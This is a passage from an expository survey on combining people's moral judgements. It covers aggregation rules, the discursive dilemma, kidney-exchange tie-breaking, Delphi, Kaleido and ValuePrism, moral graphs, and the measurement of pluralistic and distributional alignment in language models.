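A median is less sensitive to exaggeration than an average. One option is to take the middle value of each weight separately. In Feffer and colleagues' model, nobody gains by lying under this rule, but more than half the population shares the same weights, so the middle values are always the majority's. The minority then loses every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Another option is the *geometric median*, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's. In this model it also equals the majority's weights, and in general people can manipulate it by misreporting their own weights.

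A lottery solves both problems. If the system uses the weights of one randomly chosen person, nobody gains by lying, because that person's reported weights will apply unchanged. The minority also wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. How often to draw is a further difficulty. A single draw for all cars gives the minority a 30 per cent chance of deciding everything. A new draw for each accident would be fairer over time, but two identical accidents could then end differently.

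Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a different average, the *angular mean*, which is the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's weights. In both two-group examples, it lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's weights to the minority's (27 degrees in the 90-degree example and 45 degrees in the 150-degree one), so the minority wins exactly 30 per cent of disputes.

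They also prove a result for any number of groups, again assuming that options differ equally in every direction. In the long run, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least as large a share of all pairs as the group's share of the population. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts pairs that nobody disputes. In the 90-degree example, the ordinary average already agrees with the minority on 63 per cent of all pairs, but on only 26 per cent of disputed pairs.

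The angular mean also gives strange results when groups are exact opposites. Suppose the majority cares only about saving pedestrians and the minority only about saving passengers. The angular mean has to lie 54 degrees from the majority's weights, so it puts a weight of 0.59 on pedestrians and 0.81, positive or negative, on something else, such as youth. Neither group cares about youth, yet it now determines the outcome of many cases, in effect as a lottery would.

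On existing data, the choice between these rules makes little difference. Baharav and colleagues compared them on weights from 137 voters in the Moral Machine data, 404 people who judged kidney patients and 19 people who helped to design a food-donation system. The ordinary average and the angular mean were never more than 1.2 degrees apart. Their results differed noticeably only when the researchers kept just the two features that people disagreed about most. In both the Moral Machine and the kidney data, the ordinary average then gave at least one voter less than half of their proportional share, while the angular mean gave everyone at least their full share.

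But proportionality does little for a lone dissenter. In the kidney data, it entitles each of the 404 people to agreement with the collective ranking on only one pair in 404. The least satisfied person agreed with the ranking on about a third of pairs, far more than that entitlement but less than the half expected from a random ranking. None of the five rules compared did noticeably better for that person.

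### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the verdict

Counting verdicts avoids averaging weights, but it has its own problem. Suppose three members of a kidney committee must decide whether to move a patient up the list. They all agree that two good reasons are enough to move a patient up and that one is not. The possible reasons are that she has waited a long time and that she has children to support.

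| Member | Does the wait count? | Do the children count? | Move her up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority accepts each reason, and everyone agrees that two reasons are enough, yet a majority votes against moving her up. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule that treats all people alike and all questions alike, including majority voting, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to linked questions like these.

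A model that counts verdicts will leave the patient where she is, as the committee voted. But the hospital can't explain that decision by the majority's views on the reasons, because those views support moving her up.

The result depends on how the model merges the weights. Each member's weight is 1 for a reason that member counts and 0 for one they do not. The median weights are 1 and 1, so the patient's score is 2 and she moves up. The average weights are both 0.67, for a score of 1.33. If the model moves patients up when they score more than 1.5, she stays where she is, but if the threshold is 1.2, she moves up. Both thresholds express the rule that one reason is too few and two are enough, so the choice between them changes the averaged model's verdict but not Ana's, Bo's or Cy's.

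Merged weights at least give the hospital one consistent set of reasons, even when most members reject the resulting verdict. This may suit a hospital that must justify its decisions to patients, but counting verdicts is better for predicting how its committee will vote. The two methods may rarely conflict in practice. In Noothigattu and colleagues' test with two options, the averaged weights gave the same choice as the majority of modelled voters 98.2 per cent of the time.

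### Sharing out food donations

WeBuildAI, a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, combines people's judgements by counting their verdicts. The team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. Hundreds of organisations may be able to use a given donation, so somebody has to decide where it goes.

The voters were the charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the researchers fitted a model to each of 18 people, using eight features, though Baharav and colleagues' version of the data has 19 people and seven features. The features included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation. Many participants made up to 100 comparisons. Noothigattu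 and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the models predicted people's choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which each person's model ranks the possible recipients when a donation arrives, and a Borda count merges the rankings. With so few voters and no emergency, the system does not need a summary model, so each person's priorities stay separate until the vote. The Borda count still has the weakness shown above. If a food pantry that would not have won closes for the day, its absence may change which recipient gets the donation. Feffer and colleagues add that a Borda count does not necessarily prevent strategic voting.

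### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to break these ties.

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which attributes of a patient should count and which should not. Age came up most often, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking received 53 responses in favour, and general health received 44. Having dependents received only 18, and the researchers dropped it along with everything less popular.

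They turned the top three attributes into eight patient types, and 289 other workers judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers pooled the answers and gave each type a score p, such that the probability of choosing type i over type j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the logistic formula in another form. The table shows how often people chose each type, and its score.

| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen | Score |
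|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

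The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions with that many, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one type with three of another.

In 20 five-year simulations of the algorithm, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Most of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Using the scores to break ties greatly affects these patients' chances of a match.

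Noothigattu and colleagues object to such scores because a score four times as high does not make a patient four times as important. Freedman and colleagues accept this point. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. This largely answers the objection when the scores are used only to break ties, because the result then depends almost entirely on the order of the patient types. It would not answer the objection for an algorithm that could weigh one transplant against two.

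Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. A real system would need finer categories than "30" and "70", expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

### The moral choices inside an aggregation rule

Baum and Slavkovik call combining considerations *moral aggregation* and combining different people's views *social aggregation*. Their example of moral aggregation is a program that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child from a social media site. Removing the photograph gets a favourable mark for protecting children and an unfavourable one for suppressing a historical record. Leaving it up gets favourable marks for its historical value and for being in the public domain, and an unfavourable one for its effect on the child's dignity. If the program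 counts favourable marks, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If the program considers only the most decisive factor for each option, and those factors are history for removing it and dignity for leaving it up, both options get an unfavourable mark.

Because people disagree about how to combine moral considerations, designers often aggregate many people's judgements instead, hoping to avoid the choice. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this "merely relocates" the moral choice, because someone still has to decide who has a say, how to record their views and which rule to use. Noothigattu and colleagues' system supports this point, since it models each voter on the assumption that considerations add up, and only then combines the voters.

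Some questions may not belong in a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's condition that certain decisions should be left to individuals. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want a phone that blocks nude pictures, whatever most users think. Sen also proved that no rule can always leave such decisions to individuals and also meet other attractive conditions, so a designer has to choose which decisions to leave to them.

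"Merely" is too strong, because people who cannot agree on whom to save may still agree on a fair way to decide, and in Baharav and colleagues' original data five different rules led to nearly the same result. The choice of voters and features may matter more than the choice of rule, since no rule can recover the views of people who were not asked. Freedman and colleagues asked online workers, who need not have had any connection with kidney disease, and kept three features, whereas WeBuildAI asked the people who give, carry and receive the food.

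## Models that learn from text without a fixed list

Freedman and colleagues had to choose three attributes of kidney patients before anyone could judge how much each attribute mattered. A *language model*, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, doesn't need a list of attributes chosen in advance. A modeller can describe a case in ordinary words and let the model learn from examples which details change people's verdicts. If the description mentions that someone made a promise under threat, the threat is part of the input even if the modeller never thought about threats.

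The test for a sufficient list still applies, except that F(c) is now the text of the case. The model cannot respond to a fact that nobody wrote down. It may also miss a fact that is in the text if it did not learn from its training examples that such facts matter.

### Delphi and the Norm Bank

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model, Delphi, to predict how American crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) judge everyday situations. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns one of three classes (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short comment such as "it's rude".

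They built it from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They chose UNICORN because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, you have to know that live wires are dangerous to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets.

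| Source | Contents | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations, with rules of thumb about them | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short narratives with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts that may express prejudice | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios with clear answers | 21,000 |

The collection's 1.7 million items come from a smaller number of human judgements, because the researchers used templates to turn one judgement into several. For example, they took "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". Nearly nine in ten of the items come from Social Chemistry, so any gap in that dataset is largely a gap in the whole collection.

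Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on a sample of 1,000 examples that it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority accepted 92.8 per cent of them. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, scored 79.5 per cent. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now several generations old, so this result does not show how current models would compare. The comparison was also uneven, because only Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on just 0.1 per cent of the data. GPT-4 may therefore have scored lower largely because it was unfamiliar with the kind of answer the Norm Bank contains.

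Delphi's handling of context is more impressive. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. A weighted sum would need an interaction term for each of these exceptions, whereas Delphi learned them from examples. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding more and more context to simple actions. Delphi's judgements always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

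These cases are still easy in that the model never has to work out which details are relevant. A phrase such as "to save a child" is in the sentence because it matters.

### Gaps in the examples

A model that learns from examples can omit a consideration because the people who wrote and labelled the examples omitted it. According to Jiang and colleagues, the Norm Bank comes mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, although many people there consider it unclean. More examples from the same crowdworkers would probably not correct this, because the custom is not theirs.

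Some kinds of case are also rare in the data. Delphi made mistakes on queries such as "mass genocide for greater good", which set an enormous wrong against a vague benefit. The answer is so obvious that few people would write it down.

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, but 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected 0.2 per cent overall. Some of the original errors may therefore be due to ambiguous wording, since a statement that people have a right can be read as a description of how the world treats them.

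Jiang and colleagues then collected new labels for 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about gender, race or other identities. After training on these as well, the model rejected 0.7 per cent of the original statements. Adding examples therefore works, but only for gaps that somebody has noticed, and the same is true of adding features to a list.

### Facts buried in a longer story

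Most written test cases are short, and their writers have already removed nearly all irrelevant detail. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The table shows how many papers used each method.

| What the evaluation did | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
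| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Tested how the model weighs relevant facts | 23 |
| Took cases from real life | 14 |
| Tested whether the model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |
| Gave the model a raw stream of information | 1 |
| Checked whether the stated justification really produced the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues argue that tidy cases do "99% of the work" for the model. The figure is rhetorical, but the complaint is reasonable. Someone who describes a real quarrel to a friend has to choose what to mention, and may leave out the fact that would change the friend's mind. Like the friend, a language model can ask questions, which gives it an advantage over a model with a fixed set of inputs. Hardly any of the evaluations test whether models ask when they should.

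*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), tested six language models and a group of lay people on less tidy cases, using 12 published moral scenarios. The models and the people had to identify the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without being asked which verdict they agreed with.

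For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection of realistic stories, so that no model could have been trained on them. They removed morally loaded wording and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new people compared the answers.

They report the results on a logistic scale, which can be converted into the chance that a model's answer beats the lay person's. The table gives this chance for the question of who better identified the relevant facts, but only where the difference was statistically significant.

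| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models did better than people on the published scenarios. On the new ones none did, and three did worse. The paper calls this a "striking reversal", which is accurate for DeepSeek and Claude but too strong for the group. The effects are also modest, since even the weakest model won about two comparisons in five.

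The cause of the drop is uncertain, because the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and untidy, and either change could explain it. The lay answers were not typical, because the researchers picked the best of several for each scenario. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have influenced the comparisons. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any question, which might mean that expertise doesn't help with such cases or that the people comparing the answers could not recognise it.

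All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the experiment is weak evidence about how current models would do. It is still relevant to how to test them, because a high score on tidy scenarios does not establish that a model would find the relevant facts in a hospital file or a long email thread. Testing that ability requires material of that kind.

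### Features that nobody can read

A network like Delphi has presumably learned something like features, but they are unlabelled and spread over billions of parameters, so the modeller has no list to check for missing considerations.

One alternative is to give the model moral questionnaires designed for people. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with reworded versions of three of these. In Delphi's answers, personal autonomy scored higher than community and divinity, and care and fairness scored higher than loyalty, authority and purity. The answers agreed with every item about treating everyone's welfare as equally important and with none about harming some people for the greater good. These results resemble the views of younger Americans, and the workers on the platform that supplied much of the data tend to be younger and more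 educated than the US population.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the ranking may partly measure how Delphi processes words such as "rarely" and "sometimes". Fraser and colleagues had to add these words to separate the foundations, because Delphi's answers agreed with all the statements in one part of the moral foundations questionnaire and rejected almost all their direct negations. Second, questionnaires are themselves fixed lists. They can show that Delphi's answers favour care over loyalty, but not that it has learned to respond to something the questionnaire leaves out, such as privacy or sentence length.

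Jiang and colleagues tried to make the reasoning visible with a hybrid system. It splits a situation into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". An optimisation program then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, and the majority of that set decides. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult user queries and fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. A reader can trace which verdicts led to the result and can read the ten rules. But Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation count three times as much as a rule, and the reasons for those verdicts remain hidden.

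### Naming values with an open vocabulary

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, took a middle course. Their model writes out the considerations in each case instead of choosing them from a list. They filtered 1.3 million queries that people had typed into Delphi's public website down to 31,000 situations. For each situation, GPT-4 generated relevant values, rights and duties, marked whether each supports the action, opposes it or could do either, and explained why.

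The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation. Many recur, so only about 21,600 are distinct: 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties.

They then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to do the same for new situations. It generates 100 candidates, scores each for relevance, and discards irrelevant and repetitive ones until about eight remain. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, the paper's examples include honesty, which opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. Kaleido discards economic well-being because its relevance score is low.

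The direction of an entry can also change with the situation. Consent could support or oppose "Leticia kisses Marco", but it opposes "Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree". If Marco is sick, health also becomes relevant. Dancy's holism predicts this kind of variation, and a single fixed weight for consent cannot represent it.

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of ValuePrism, with three people reviewing each entry. All three rated an entry good 91 per cent of the time and accepted its direction 87 per cent of the time. When asked to add anything missing, they made a suggestion only 0.35 per cent of the time.

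That last figure is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems, because the crowdworkers saw a plausible list first, and thinking of an eighth consideration takes more effort than approving seven. A better test of ValuePrism would start with an open question, as Keswani and colleagues' interviews did. People would write their own list of considerations for each situation, and the researchers would count how many GPT-4 had missed.

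More direct evidence also shows a gap between Kaleido and people. For each of 700 entries, the researchers asked 18 people whether it was relevant. The correlation between Kaleido's relevance score and the share who said yes was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. The researchers explain that Kaleido learned to predict what GPT-4 would write, which is not quite the same as what people find relevant.

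To find out whose values were missing, they recruited 613 people from varied social groups, who judged 683 entries in 100 situations. They found no significant differences between the groups, though this does not prove that there are none. All 613 people lived in the United States. The situations are also biased, because they came from people who chose to try a moral judgement website.

Kaleido can also produce a verdict. For an action a, it calculates

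V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where R(v|a) is the relevance of entry v to the action and V(v|a) is its direction, from opposing to supporting. This is a weighted sum again. Unlike in Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the weights can change from case to case, but the entries still simply add up.

An advantage of this method is that the named values actually determine the verdict, and a user can set any of them to zero and see what changes. Kaleido was less accurate than Delphi, with 77.9 per cent against 86.2 per cent on the ETHICS cases and 48.2 against 78.0 per cent on Social Chemistry. Delphi had trained on both datasets and Kaleido on neither, so the comparison does not show how much the readable format reduces accuracy.

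### Values that people describe in conversation

In ValuePrism, a language model generates the values and people check them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) draw values from people instead in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviews participants about how an AI system should respond to a particular request, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time.

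The chatbot condenses the answers into a *values card*, with a title, a summary and a short list of things to attend to. The list includes only what the person values for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion would go on a card. The format separates values that share a name. One card about honesty might concern admitting the limits of one's evidence, another avoiding misunderstanding, and a third speaking in a way that feels authentic.

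Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in a given context. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against a further concern. These judgements form a *moral graph*, in which each link records a context, a card, and another card that people consider wiser in that context. The graph therefore needs no common unit of value, which avoids some of the problems of putting all values on one scale. The judgements could still form a cycle, as majority votes can.

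The trial used 500 Americans, chosen to represent the US population, and three deliberately divisive requests. OpenAI funded it, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

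These are good results for a process that has to win people's acceptance. They do not show that the graph covers the considerations people weigh, because a participant can feel well represented by a card that omits something they would have mentioned in another case. Three requests also cover very little of morality, and nobody outside the United States took part.

The card format excludes some considerations by design. If a participant says that abortion is murder, the chatbot treats this as a slogan and asks about the person's own choices. Klingefjord and colleagues want to get past ideology to something more personal, and sometimes they may succeed. But a person can sincerely believe that an act is forbidden regardless of what anyone attends to, as many people do about protected values. Such a rule doesn't fit naturally on a card, although Kaleido could list it as a duty.

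### Fifteen theories instead of a list of values

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed list, but of moral theories. It describes each case with three numbers, which show how far each family of theories accounts for it: consequentialism (α), based on outcomes; virtue ethics (β), based on character; and deontology (γ), based on duties and rights. The numbers add up to 1, so every case is a point in a triangle, or *simplex*. Each family has five sub-theories, and the fifteen include rule utilitarianism, the ethics of care and Kantian deontology.

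They assembled 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory, mostly from stories posted on online forums. Where they could not find enough, they used the language model DeepSeek to create more. DeepSeek also assigned the values of α, β and γ, after an expert had found its scores the closest to those of human annotators. Standard classifiers then combined these scores with the text and features such as the severity of the consequences.

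The system picked the right sub-theory 88.89 per cent of the time, compared with 85.56 per cent without the scores from DeepSeek and 77.78 per cent with the text alone. Each percentage matches a whole number of cases out of 90, which suggests that the test had 90 cases. If so, the DeepSeek scores added only three correct answers. The system also predicts a theory label, not a moral judgement, so even perfect accuracy would not show whether people approve of the act.

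A point in the triangle makes any two cases easy to compare, but it loses information. Its numbers must add up to 1, so it shows only the balance between the theories. A trivial favour and a terrible dilemma could both be at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The point doesn't record direction either, since a duty to tell the truth and a duty to keep a secret can both raise γ. Aijaz and colleagues say their 15 sub-theories are not exhaustive, but a longer list would still not record which promise, risk or friendship was at stake.

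### One lie, described in two ways

Suppose Maya gives a dull speech at a wedding and asks Sam what he thought of it. Sam tells her it was lovely. In a second version, Sam had promised beforehand to give her an honest opinion.

A modeller who uses the six revised moral foundations as features would probably record that care supports the lie and leave the other five at zero. Both versions would then get the same description and the same prediction. The six foundations include no feature for honesty or promises, the two main reasons against what Sam did.

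An open vocabulary can include both. The next table applies Kaleido's formula with invented numbers.

| Entry | Relevance | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 |
| Honesty | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Duty to keep promises (second version only) | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 |

The total is +0.09 for the first version, slightly in favour of the lie, and −0.55 for the second. The model can distinguish the two versions even though nobody thought of promises when designing it.

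But suppose Kaleido also generates "duty to tell the truth" for the first version, with a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of −0.8. The total is again −0.55, but now because the model has counted honesty twice. Kaleido filters out entries with similar wording, but people express the same idea in many ways, and some may see honesty and a duty to tell the truth as different considerations. A reader cannot tell from the total alone whether it fell because the model added a new reason or because it repeated one in different words.

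An open vocabulary also makes people harder to compare. With six fixed features, a modeller can estimate six weights for each respondent and compare them across the group. But if the vocabulary is open, one person's explanation may mention honesty, another's trust and a third's respect, and it is unclear whether they disagree. There is also too little data for each entry in the vocabulary. Even in ValuePrism, an entry occurs only about ten times on average, and a duty fewer than six times.

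A text's score for a value can also depend on which model assigns it. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several language models score how strongly texts expressed a given value, from −10 to 10. The models' scores differed in sign for 48 per cent of the texts. When the models ranked texts against one another instead, the share fell to 29 per cent.

To make values comparable, the same researchers used Kaleido to generate candidates, then reviewed them by hand and merged the overly specific ones into broader entries. This left 158 duties, 142 values and 107 rights. The result is again a fixed list, but it has 407 entries instead of six and came from a wide range of written situations instead of a theory. A modeller could use an open vocabulary to find considerations and a list like this one to compare people. The model would then probably record Sam's promise as a duty to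 keep promises, but it might omit the fact that Maya had asked for honesty because she was about to give the same speech again.

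## Representing moral disagreement instead of an average

A model usually gives one verdict for everyone, whether it describes Sam's lie about Maya's speech with six features or 407. Suppose that 55 per cent of a town's people think the lie acceptable. As with the car dilemma that split 1,000 people evenly, this total could come from mild opinions across the town or from two opposed groups. For example, 90 per cent of the younger half might approve, but only 20 per cent of the older half. A program that outputs the majority verdict returns "acceptable" in either case.

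Reporting "55 per cent" is better because it shows that nearly half the town disagrees, but it doesn't show whether the town is divided. To show that, a model must make separate predictions for different people or groups, or use a scale that records how strongly people feel.

### Three forms of pluralism

Researchers who want language models to reflect varied human views, not one averaged preference, call their aim *pluralistic alignment*. "Pluralism" here mainly concerns disagreement between people, not the number of basic values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms:

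- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophical school or a single value.
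- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

For Sam's lie, the three forms produce different outputs and need different tests.

| Form | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Some people think the lie was kind, and others think Maya deserved the truth | Does it cover the views people hold, and only those? |
| Steerable | "Wrong", when told to put honesty first | Do people who put honesty first agree? |
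| Distributional | "Acceptable" in 55 runs out of 100 and "wrong" in 45 | How far is this from people's own split? |

The Overton test has two parts, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call coverage and validity in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. If people hold four views and a model lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many views as possible, even if nobody held some of them.

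Overton pluralism suits someone who wants advice, but it can create false balance by presenting a view that 3 per cent of people hold alongside one that 97 per cent hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

An earlier system produced Overton answers by combining several models of different communities with another model that summarised their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce these answers on its own. The earlier system's additional models may not have helped much, since *VITAL* (2025) found that just prompting an ordinary model covered more values on health questions than the multi-model system did.

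### Scoring and training a predicted split

Scoring a distributional model requires measuring the distance between two splits of answers. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the gaps between them, which equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one split into the other. *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far each answer would have to move along a scale.

| | Acceptable | Unsure | Wrong | Total variation | Wasserstein |
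|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 20% | 30% | | |
| Prediction A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Prediction B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both predictions misplace the 30 per cent who answered "wrong". Prediction A moves them one step, to "unsure", and prediction B moves them two steps, to "acceptable". Total variation is the same for both errors, but Wasserstein distance is twice as large for the second.

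A small overall distance can hide large errors within groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still predicts the correct overall share of 50 per cent, but its total variation distance within each group is 0.6.

To train a model to match a split, a modeller can minimise the *cross-entropy*,

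loss = −Σ P(y) log Q(y),

where P(y) is the share of people who gave answer y and Q(y) is the predicted share. If 55 per cent of people answer "acceptable" and the rest "wrong", a prediction of 90 per cent acceptable has a loss of 1.09, a prediction of 70 per cent has 0.74, and the loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the prediction is 55 per cent. If the modeller had recorded only the majority verdict, P("acceptable") would be 1, and training would push the prediction towards 100 per cent.

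Language models first learn from text by many writers, so they pick up some of the variety in those writers' views. Developers then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which seems to narrow the range. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this step with people's answers to international opinion surveys. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match, and nearly all the other models they tested also got worse. The dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* reports similar losses and proposes to remedy them with further training on more than 40 datasets that require a model to match many different spreads of answers.

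In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used cross-entropy to train a small model with one billion parameters on people's answers to American opinion surveys. On questions left out of training, the model's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Making the original model's answers less extreme by the same amount on every question reduced the distance only to 0.17. The trained model had therefore learned something about opinion beyond the fact that people disagree. Training on one topic nearly always helped with others, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions.

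The training also had side effects. The survey model did worse on a general knowledge test. A second model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but tended to tell jokes without the punchline. Larger models might be less affected. The survey questions were mostly about political opinion, so the results only suggest that the method would work for moral verdicts.

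Modellers also have to decide which of a language model's splits to use. One consists of the probabilities that determine its answers, and the other is the list of percentages it writes when asked how a group would respond. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that the written percentages were closer to people's real answers, but that the two splits had different top answers for 37 per cent of questions in an international survey. They therefore mix them:

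mixed split = w × answer probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages.

Suppose a model writes that 55 per cent of people accept Sam's lie but answers "acceptable" only 10 per cent of the time. Giving the model's own answers a weight w of 0.2 lowers the estimate to 46 per cent, so "wrong" becomes the top answer. Across six models, mixing raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but also increased the total variation distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. This trade-off is reasonable for someone who will use the model's answers in place of people's, but the written percentages are better for someone who only wants to estimate opinion.

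Predicting individuals' judgements is also a different goal from predicting a group's split. Suppose 55 of the 100 people in a town judge an act acceptable and 45 judge it wrong. A model that predicts "acceptable" for everyone is right 55 times, but its predicted split is 100 to 0. If it assigns 55 "acceptable" and 45 "wrong" predictions at random, it matches the town's split but is right only about 50 times. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that some changes to prompt wording involve this kind of trade-off.

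### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

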